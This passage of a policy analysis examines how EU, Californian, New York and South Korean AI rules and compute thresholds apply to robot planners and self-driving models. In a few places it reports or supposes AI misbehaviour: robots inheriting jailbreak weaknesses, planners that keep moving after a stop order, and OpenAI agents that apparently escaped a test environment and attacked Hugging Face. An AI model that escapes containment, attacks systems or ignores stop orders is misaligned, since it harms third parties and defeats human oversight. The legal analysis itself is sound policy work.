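Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's total training compute includes the compute used to produce any existing weights (trained parameters) it reuses. For example, if a developer makes a planner by adding 10²² operations of robot training to a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵, the planner's total is just over 3 × 10²⁵. The base model alone was already above the systemic-risk threshold.

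The total also includes the operations used to generate private synthetic data, such as video generated by a robot company. Whether it includes conventional physics simulation is less clear. The rule on synthetic data refers to forward passes, in which a neural network turns an input into an output, and a physics simulator doesn't need a neural network. But the Commission also has a general rule that companies should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which could cover simulation.

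Distillation gets more generous treatment, because the company can leave out the compute used to train the large "parent" model. Suppose the parent has 200 billion parameters and took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private data, then trains a robot planner with 4 billion parameters on that data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the sums are

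generating the data: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³

training the planner: 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²²

The total is about 4.2 × 10²³, less than a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the company had fine-tuned the parent instead, the total would be above 5 × 10²⁵, more than a hundred times as much.

The Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's own parameters when it applies the 10²³ test of whether a model is general-purpose. This makes the planner's figure even smaller, at 2.4 × 10²².

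Two sensible reasons to exempt the parent's training are that a small model rarely learns everything its parent can do, and that a company distilling someone else's model may not know how much compute the parent took. But a robot needs only some of the parent's abilities. If the small planner can direct a humanoid around a kitchen as well as the large one could, the physical danger is about the same, even though the small planner's countable compute is less than 1% of the large one's.

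### The same training by two companies

Suppose Google gives one of its released frontier models a further 10²² operations of robot training. The European Commission would treat the robot version as the same model. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes any later work on the model that the original provider does or pays someone else to do. If the frontier model poses systemic risk, Google must keep assessing and reducing that risk in the robot version too.

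By this logic, ER 2 is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the same duties apply to it. The on-device model is harder to classify. Google itself developed it from a Gemma model, so it should be part of Gemma's lifecycle, but a model that outputs only movement would normally be outside the rules for general-purpose models. The guidelines don't settle which consideration takes priority.

The start-up would usually have no duties as a model provider. It would become the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the start-up could use up to 10²⁵ without passing that mark, a thousand times what it did use.

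Google has to assess the model it released, but the model rules don't require anyone to examine how the start-up's training changed it. That training might, for example, have made the model worse at detecting when a person is too close. The start-up could still have duties under other parts of the law as the maker of an AI system or a machine.

It may also be unclear who made the modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is. If a robot maker fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer might therefore keep the duties.

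The Commission made the test relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would be stricter for companies that modify large models. As a side effect, a robot company with a bigger base model can use more compute to modify it before reaching the threshold.

### Real robot training and the one-third rule

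Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used about 10²³ operations for robot training, on top of about 4.8 × 10²³ for earlier training. If an outside company had done the robot training on someone else's base model, it would have used 10²³ / (4.8 × 10²³), or about 21%, of the base model's training compute. That is below one third, so the company would not have become a model provider.

The result can change if the company doesn't know how much compute the base model took and can't estimate it. The European Commission then uses one of its own thresholds in place of the missing figure. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit becomes one third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²². The GR00T-N1.5 run took three times that, so the company would become a provider. For a base model with systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 33 times the compute of that run.

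| Base model | Its training compute | Limit for the modifier | Does 10²³ of robot training exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 2 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² | Yes |
| Inherited part of GR00T-N1.5 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ | No |
| Ordinary general-purpose model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |
| Model with systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Model as large as Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | No |

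The fallback gives robot companies a reason to ask for the original model's training compute, and it applies only when they can't reasonably get or estimate that figure, though it seems odd that a company could acquire duties because it doesn't know something about another company's model.

The GR00T-N1.5 example uses Nvidia's figures but doesn't describe Nvidia's own legal position. The one-third test applies only to developers who modify someone else's model, so it would not apply to any part of the base model that Nvidia had made itself. Nvidia also left the vision-language model unchanged, so it arguably didn't modify the base model at all.

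The 21% figure is also uncertain. The Commission allows companies a 30% error margin on the compute they report. If the compute for robot training were 30% higher than Epoch AI's figure and the inherited compute 30% lower, the share would be 39%, over the limit. Epoch AI's errors could be larger still, because it was estimating from outside the company.

A company that exceeded the limit when modifying an ordinary model would take on limited duties. It would have to document the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data would need to cover only the data it had added. But if it exceeded the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model, the Commission would presume that the modified version also had high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

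Few robot companies are likely to face that soon. If robot-specific training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the total compute of leading robot models, it would rise from 10²³ in June 2025 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ in autumn 2027. It would not reach the limit for a base model known to be as large as Grok 4 until about 2030. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

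A customer that adapts a finished model to its own robot uses far less compute still. Parada says Google's on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to learn to control a new two-armed robot. Suppose each example lasts a minute and contains ten images a second, with 500 tokens per image. If the model has 4 billion parameters and is trained on the data ten times, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. These assumptions are invented, but the result is less than 1/2,000 of the lowest limit in the table.

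That much training can still change a robot's abilities. When Google DeepMind tested the on-device model on one robot that was new to it, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the model got more hours of data per task, and on another it rose from 6.7% to 53.3%. One could call this a significant change in capabilities, which is the Commission's underlying standard, but the one-third test would miss it.

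### Whether the base developer must consider physical harm

If the robot company has no duties as a model provider, the duties of the base model's developer matter more. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

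Physical accidents, such as a robot crushing someone's hand, are not on that list. An attack on a fleet of robots might fall under cyberattacks if the base model helped to carry it out. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety, so a developer could decide to study physical accidents. Because a systemic risk has to be able to spread at scale, a planning flaw shared by a hundred thousand robots would be a reasonable candidate, but a flaw in one company's robot arm would not.

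The duty to report serious incidents goes further. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, applies it to any malfunction of a systemic-risk model that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, which under the AI Act's definition include death and serious harm to a person's health or to property. If ER 2 inherits systemic-risk status and one of its faulty plans causes a humanoid to seriously injure someone, Google would have to report the injury. But the report would come after the harm was done, and Google might not learn of the injury unless the robot's maker or owner told it.

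Google's own safety work pays much more attention to bodies and movement than the Code does. For particular robots running the on-device model, Google DeepMind tracked collision rates, motion quality and how well the model handled unfamiliar situations. The model card names these measures but doesn't give the results. The tests mainly involved stationary two-armed robots, and the card excludes the risks of robots that walk or move their whole bodies.

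Google tested whether the planner follows safety instructions and notices people nearby. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner stopped a humanoid when someone was close and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google also introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to an action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

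Some of the other scores are reasons not to rely on the planner alone. When ER 2 watched a video and judged which fifth of a task the robot had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time, which Hansen and Xu say was better than competing frontier models. It did better at finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy, but its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

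Google DeepMind presents the AI as only part of a robot's protection. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice should cover. One layer deals with the meaning of instructions, another with physical safety and a third with how people operate the robot. For the on-device model, the company recommends separate controls for collisions, balance and force, plus safety mechanisms in the hardware. Much of this protection has to come from whoever builds or installs the robot, since a model developer can't fit an emergency stop to a robot it has no access to.

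The planner's conditions of use also shift responsibility to customers. Google DeepMind bars them from using the planner for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other areas "where safety protocols are vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this might exclude much of what people want humanoids to do, since a robot that carries pans around a kitchen could foreseeably injure someone. The restriction may help Google in a dispute with a customer, but it doesn't make the robot safer if the customer ignores it.

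A compute threshold therefore identifies a developer that knows a lot about the model and can test it properly. But the duties it triggers mostly concern dangers other than those from robots, and Google's most relevant tests cover risks beyond the four that the Code would require it to assess.

### Weaknesses the robot inherits

The base developer's misuse testing does matter for robots in one respect. A robot that runs on a language model can inherit the model's vulnerability to jailbreaking, as Perlo and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the weakness, and the base developer is usually better placed to find it than the robot company, which may not understand the model well enough. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also fix the problem for every connected robot at once. Robots with their own copy stay vulnerable until someone updates them.

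Google DeepMind points out that the on-device model can't write harmful content, because it outputs only physical actions. That makes it safer in some ways, but it still accepts written instructions, and a harmful action by a robot is worse than harmful text. Google suggests pairing such models with an embodied-reasoning model that can judge whether an instruction is safe. ER 2 can do this, but developers access it over the internet, and many companies will choose the on-device model because their robots work offline. Those robots would need another way to screen instructions.

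A compute threshold can prompt misuse testing of the base model, but this may not make robots built on it safer, because a model that refuses dangerous written requests may not recognise a dangerous movement. A request to put a bottle on a shelf seems harmless as text, but carrying it out is dangerous if the bottle contains acid and the shelf is above a child's bed.

### When a frontier model controls the robot

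So far, most robot companies have relied on small base models and their own data. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that a frontier model could change that quickly. Above some level of ability, frontier models might control robots directly or greatly improve how companies train them. Forecasts based only on robot models would then underestimate how fast robots could improve.

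The essay suggests that frontier models might build simulations realistic enough to replace much of the data that people now collect by operating robots remotely. They might work out details of movement that ordinary video doesn't show, such as how hard a hand was gripping, or invent better training methods. A robotics company could then improve its robots soon after a new frontier model came out, without waiting to record more demonstrations.

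But the same essay describes progress in robotics and frontier models as only weakly linked. Physical Intelligence's π0, the predecessor of π0.5, used an open model with 3 billion parameters to interpret images and instructions, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Models of that size already recognise objects and follow instructions well enough for the job, so a better one doesn't necessarily make the robot move better. It also allows that there may be no substitute for slow, real-world data collection. AI coding tools have been very useful in neighbouring fields but had not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which might be evidence for that view.

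Earlier tests supported the sceptical side, though the results depended heavily on how researchers connected the model to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), frontier models directly commanded a simulated arm and completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a general-purpose agent with no robot training reached 88.2% after one round of human feedback on LIBERO, the benchmark from which Berman and colleagues adapted their tasks. Such a large gap makes it risky to judge a model's physical abilities from a single test.

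Within weeks of the August essay, results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the link look stronger. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested the general-purpose model on RoboDojo, a benchmark of tasks in which robots handle objects. The model succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials and ranked above all 40 public robot control programs on the leaderboard. The researchers warn against expecting the same from other frontier models.

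Astra did far better on tasks that depend on memory, such as keeping count or remembering where an object went. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best system on the leaderboard. People scored 90.5%, but controlled the robot in a different way. These tasks may favour a frontier model, which is already good at remembering and reasoning.

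Physical skill is still a problem. In *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled two robot arms directly. It put a square piece on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. It always identified the right objects and what to do with them, but models trained for robots were better at carrying out the movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that Astra beats existing methods by wide margins overall, but that its success depends heavily on the task. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cautions that the early Astra studies focus on particular benchmarks and settings, so they give only a partial account of what the model can do.

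Speed is an even bigger obstacle for walking robots. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The researchers kept pausing the simulation during that time, but a real humanoid would have fallen over long before the second command arrived. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give fewer than one. Speed matters less for a fixed arm, which can wait for its next instruction without falling.

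For now, the more practical arrangement is for a frontier model to supervise a faster robot model. The study of Astra's slow walking also tested Astra paired with π0.5, and the pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Google similarly divides the work between a planner and an action model. The essay's claim of a weak link still fits how most companies train their robot models, but less well now that a frontier model can take over part of the control.

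Frontier models that control robots remotely pose a different problem for the one-third rule. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) describes how these models could operate many kinds of robot over the internet without special training for each one. The robots might need only a software update that gives the model access to their sensors and motors. Isola notes that the connection could be hacked and that dedicated robot systems still perform much better.

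A company that used a frontier model this way would do no robot training, so it would have no training compute to compare with one third of the original model's. It would be building an AI system around someone else's model, and under the European Commission's guidelines the original developer would remain the model's provider. The compute threshold would at least apply to the right model, because the robot's new abilities would come from the same training run that put the model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

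That is an advantage over setting a threshold for robot models, most of which would stay far below it. A frontier developer could test how well a new model controls common robots before releasing it, much as Anthropic has begun to do with Claude. The developer could then warn robot makers if the model had suddenly become much better at controlling robots, or if it moved them confidently but clumsily near people. The Code of Practice doesn't specifically call for such a test, and even a good one would cover only the robots the developer had thought to try.

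## California's frontier law and others like it, applied to a robot maker

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places special duties on developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 900 times the estimated training compute of the robot model OpenVLA. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as having systemic risk, but no official in California has a similar power.

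Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, describes it as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made companies liable if their models caused serious harm.

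### Who has duties under SB 53

SB 53 defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Such a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

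Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as the release date, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

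Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. They must summarise the results of their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of the models.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company above the compute threshold therefore has duties but faces no fine under that clause.

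Most of this depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The danger must be that a frontier model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
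- evade the control of its developer or user

### A start-up and a frontier developer

A robotics start-up whose largest model took 10²³ operations to train has no duties under SB 53, because the threshold is a thousand times higher. Even if its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading robot models, reaching the threshold would take more than four and a half years. The model would also have to qualify as a foundation model, which is doubtful if it outputs only movements.

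Suppose a large frontier developer has three models: a chatbot model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a robot planner made by fine-tuning the chatbot model with another 10²², and a separate action model that took 10²³. The planner's total is just over 3 × 10²⁶, so if it remains general enough, it is a frontier model and the developer must cover it in its framework. The planner needs its own transparency report if the fine-tuning was a substantial modification, and SB 53 lets the developer explain in its framework how it decides that.

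The action model is exempt, even though it moves the arm. Most of SB 53's duties concern frontier models, so a company doesn't have to assess its small models just because it also makes a frontier model. If the developer distilled the planner into a small model, that model would probably be exempt too, because the rule for counting compute doesn't mention a parent model's training.

The whistleblower rules are broader because they cover foundation models of any size made by a frontier developer. A safety employee at such a company could report a catastrophic danger from a general-purpose robot model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. An employee with similar worries at a company that makes only small robot models would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The same is probably true of Figure's former head of product safety, who says the company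 fired him for raising concerns about its humanoids.

### A robot maker that fine-tunes a frontier model

Suppose a robot maker fine-tunes the same model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using another 10²² operations. The modified model's total training compute is above 10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier model if it is still general enough. It is less clear whether the robot maker is a frontier developer.

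The definition suggests that the robot maker isn't a frontier developer. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model, and must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The robot maker used one ten-thousandth of that amount.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, in which anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model must count the compute from the original training run toward their own total. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and those include the rule that counts the original run. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps this argument a little.

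But under the broader reading, a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a freely available frontier model would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the modified model. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The broader reading also gives little meaning to the requirement that the developer itself used the compute.

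The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the training-compute count as cumulative, including later fine-tuning. That supports treating a modified model as a frontier model, but it doesn't follow that the company that modified it is a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the definitions every year, so it could recommend clearer wording.

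On the narrower reading, the robot maker could use up to 10²⁶ operations of its own before taking on any duties. The EU's one-third rule happens to give the same limit for this base model, but California's limit doesn't depend on the base model's size.

The original developer still has some responsibility. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for others to use, modify or combine with other software. A large frontier developer that supplies robot makers should therefore consider whether its model could foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe when used in their robots. The developer doesn't have to test the modified versions. On this reading, the robot maker doesn't have to publish anything about them.

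Even if a court adopted the broader reading, a small robot maker would only have to publish basic information and report critical safety incidents. It would be exempt from the framework requirement and the $1 million penalties, but a robot maker owned by a large car company would not be, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

### If a robot kills one person

If a humanoid robot running on the start-up's 10²³-FLOP model drops a crate on a warehouse worker and kills her, SB 53 does not require the start-up to report the death.

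One death is far below the catastrophic level, but if a frontier model was directing the robot, the model's developer may still have to report the death. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. Most people wouldn't use the term for a planner that misjudged the crate's weight, because it made a mistake while doing its assigned job. The term would fit much better if the planner had kept the robot moving after a supervisor ordered it to stop. The developer has to make this judgement first, and it has an interest in calling the death an ordinary accident.

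Another kind of critical safety incident occurs when someone steals a frontier model's weights, or accesses or changes them without permission, and death or injury results. A hacker altering the planner's weights to make a robot attack someone would count. Jailbreaking the same planner probably wouldn't, because it doesn't involve accessing or changing the weights.

### If a fleet injures more than fifty

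Suppose a flaw shared by a large fleet injures 200 people over a year. Even if all the injuries were serious and a frontier model caused them, they probably wouldn't meet the definition of a catastrophe, which requires a single incident. Accidents on different days in different buildings don't look like one incident, even if they have the same cause. A faulty update that made sixty robots each seriously injure someone within an hour would be more likely to meet the definition.

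The model's conduct must also be on the list. Weapons are irrelevant here, so the most likely match is unsupervised conduct that would be a listed crime if a person did it. Most robot accidents don't fit this description well. A person who knocks someone over while carrying a box hasn't normally committed assault, and murder generally requires malice. Manslaughter would be the closest match for a death caused by carelessness, but the list leaves it out.

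A court might consider only what the robots did and ignore what the model intended. If sixty people swung metal arms at their colleagues, a jury would probably call it assault. But a court could also consider what the model had detected, and a person who couldn't see anyone nearby wouldn't be guilty of assault for swinging an arm. SB 53 doesn't specify how much of the model's situation to attribute to the hypothetical person.

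The conduct must also take place with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose an operator watches forty robots on a screen and can stop any of them, but after the bad update the robots hit people within two seconds. The developer could say that the operator was supervising the robots. An injured worker could reply that the supervision wasn't meaningful because nobody could have reacted in time. The worker's argument seems better, because "meaningful" would add little if having anyone at a screen were enough.

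This part of the definition probably wouldn't apply, however, if the operator had ten minutes of warnings and wrongly decided to let the robots continue. The injuries would be just as bad, but a person had a real chance to intervene. That exclusion makes some sense in a law about AI acting on its own, but less as a test of physical danger, because people supervising machines often miss warnings.

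The last kind of conduct, evading control, requires neither a crime nor a lack of supervision. Robots that ignored repeated orders to stop might qualify. But "evading" suggests that the model did something to escape control, so a broken stop button would probably not qualify.

| Event | Robot run by a start-up's 10²³ model | Robot directed by a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A misjudged movement kills one person | No duty to report | Probably no duty to report |
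| The robot ignores an order to stop and kills one person | No duty to report | Probably a critical safety incident |
| A shared flaw seriously injures 200 people over a year | No duty to report | Probably not a catastrophe, because there was no single incident |
| A bad update seriously injures 60 people at once | No duty to report | Possibly a catastrophe, depending on the conduct and the supervision |

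Even after the worst of these events, SB 53 would mainly require the developer to report the incident. A large developer could also face a penalty if it had failed to follow its own framework. The law doesn't limit how hard a robot can push, require a recall or compensate anyone.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations without being specific enough.

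New York dropped a requirement that training cost more than $100 million when it adopted California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The change doesn't affect a robot start-up, which is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

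The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model, gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. If that is right, a frontier developer whose model lost control of a robot and hurt someone would have to report it to New York much sooner than to California.

New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The department might be able to clarify what counts as an incident involving a robot. It probably couldn't extend the act to models trained with 10²³ operations, because an agency normally can't rewrite a definition set by the legislature.

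### South Korea's two routes

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more promising for robots because it combines a compute threshold with a separate test based on use. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Act's two categories are high-performance AI, which was trained with more than a set amount of compute and whose operation may pose systemic risk, and high-impact AI, which operates in certain listed fields and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

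Cooley (2026) gives the compute threshold as 10²⁶, citing the government's notice of the act's draft decree. Companies above it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. Companies with high-impact AI must arrange human supervision, document their safety measures and create a plan to protect users. They must also try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before building it into a product.

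The start-up's 10²³ model is far below the compute threshold, but it could still count as high-impact AI. The danger to the warehouse worker would help it qualify, but the robot's field of use would also have to be on the list of covered fields. A frontier model used in a listed field could be subject to both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* noted of an earlier draft of the decree.

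Accounts of the final decree conflict. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in late December 2025 the government said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, while temporarily suspending fines. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the version the president signed on 21 January left out the drafted provisions on safety, transparency and providers' obligations. It would be surprising if the government had dropped so much in four weeks, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the act and decree together as setting baseline obligations for safety and user protection. The 10²⁶ figure is therefore probably still right, but it is less certain than California's. The high-impact category comes from the act itself, so this conflict doesn't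 affect it.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national approach to AI, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order doesn't cancel any of them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. They stay in force unless a challenge succeeds.

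*The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, reports that the task force is considering SB 53 among other laws, and that one of the task force's arguments relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. SB 53 may be vulnerable to that argument because so many of its duties require companies to publish something. Manatt considers the task force's legal theories fragile or untested. The order hasn't stopped states from passing laws, and by June 2026 they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

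Congress has considered going further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

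Congress appears not to have passed either draft by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January. The House wording would threaten both laws, but it might not affect a state rule on how close a robot may work to people, because that rule concerns using a machine, not developing a model.

### Why the drafters kept the law narrow

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems and warn the public about serious risks from them without burdening smaller companies. It named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' foundation models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that California might then need another law.

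Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

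The obvious objection to SB 53 is that a robot can do a great deal of harm without reaching fifty victims in one incident. The drafters' best reply is that the law was never meant to be the only protection. Its text says that its duties add to those under other laws, so a robot maker can't use it as a defence against a claim about a defective product. An office that watches for catastrophes might also miss important reports if it received one for every minor warehouse injury.

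California's largest AI case so far shows that the state still relies heavily on laws other than its frontier AI law, even against a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

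Neither of the laws on the title page has a compute threshold, so the attorney general could in principle also use them against a robot start-up. But they work mostly after something has gone wrong, and the state has to find out about it first. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the attorney general also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents.

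The same problem makes the drafters' reply less convincing for robots. An early cluster of minor injuries could reveal a flaw before a fleet grows to a hundred thousand machines, but SB 53 doesn't require a start-up to report any of them. It only encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. They are unlikely to change this, because SB 53 instructs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The leading models are now trained with around 10²⁷ operations, so the department has more reason to suggest raising the threshold than lowering it towards the compute used to train robot models.

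## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of embodied AI that is already in wide use and can kill people. Cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla sells a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner supervises. American road-safety regulators oversee both without asking how much compute was used to train them, and neither company appears to have published a figure.

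### Waymo's research models

The best public evidence on training compute for driving comes from Waymo engineers. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model received five seconds of history, including the road layout, traffic lights and the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Like OpenVLA, the models treated each small movement as a token.

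These models were tiny, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. Two details give a rough idea of their training compute. The engineers later fine-tuned the models with 10¹⁵ operations each, about a thousandth of what the smallest model's main training had used, and their training budgets spanned a little more than a factor of 100. That implies a range from about 10¹⁸ to somewhat above 10²⁰. The usual formula gives a similar upper figure. The dataset had 541 million examples of 849 tokens each, so one pass through it with the largest model would take roughly

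6 × (1.18 × 10⁸) × (4.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰

This is about 300 times less than the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³, but it covers only research models, not the system in cars on the road. The research models worked from a description of the scene that other software had extracted from the car's sensor data, and the total leaves out the compute used to train that software. Waymo says in *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the findings benefit the system in its cars. That system could be far larger than anything in the study, and no sound public estimate of its training compute exists.

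The study is more informative about the link between compute and danger. Baniodeh and colleagues let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, and models trained with more compute failed less often. This fits poorly with a rule that treats high compute as a sign of risk. Failures included collisions, but also runs in which the model got much further or much less far along the route than a human driver had, so the failure rate isn't a crash rate. The engineers also caution that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a law for driving performance.

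For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. According to the fitted trends, 100 times as much compute is best used to train a model about 18 times as large on about eight times as much data. Small models suit cars, which have to react quickly using the computer on board. Driving data is also easier to collect than data for robot arms, because a car can learn from the traffic around it. Ten miles of watching other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers.

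Waymo doesn't claim that better models alone are enough. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because Thirumalai was criticising competitors that rely on a single AI system for all the driving.

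### Tesla's chips

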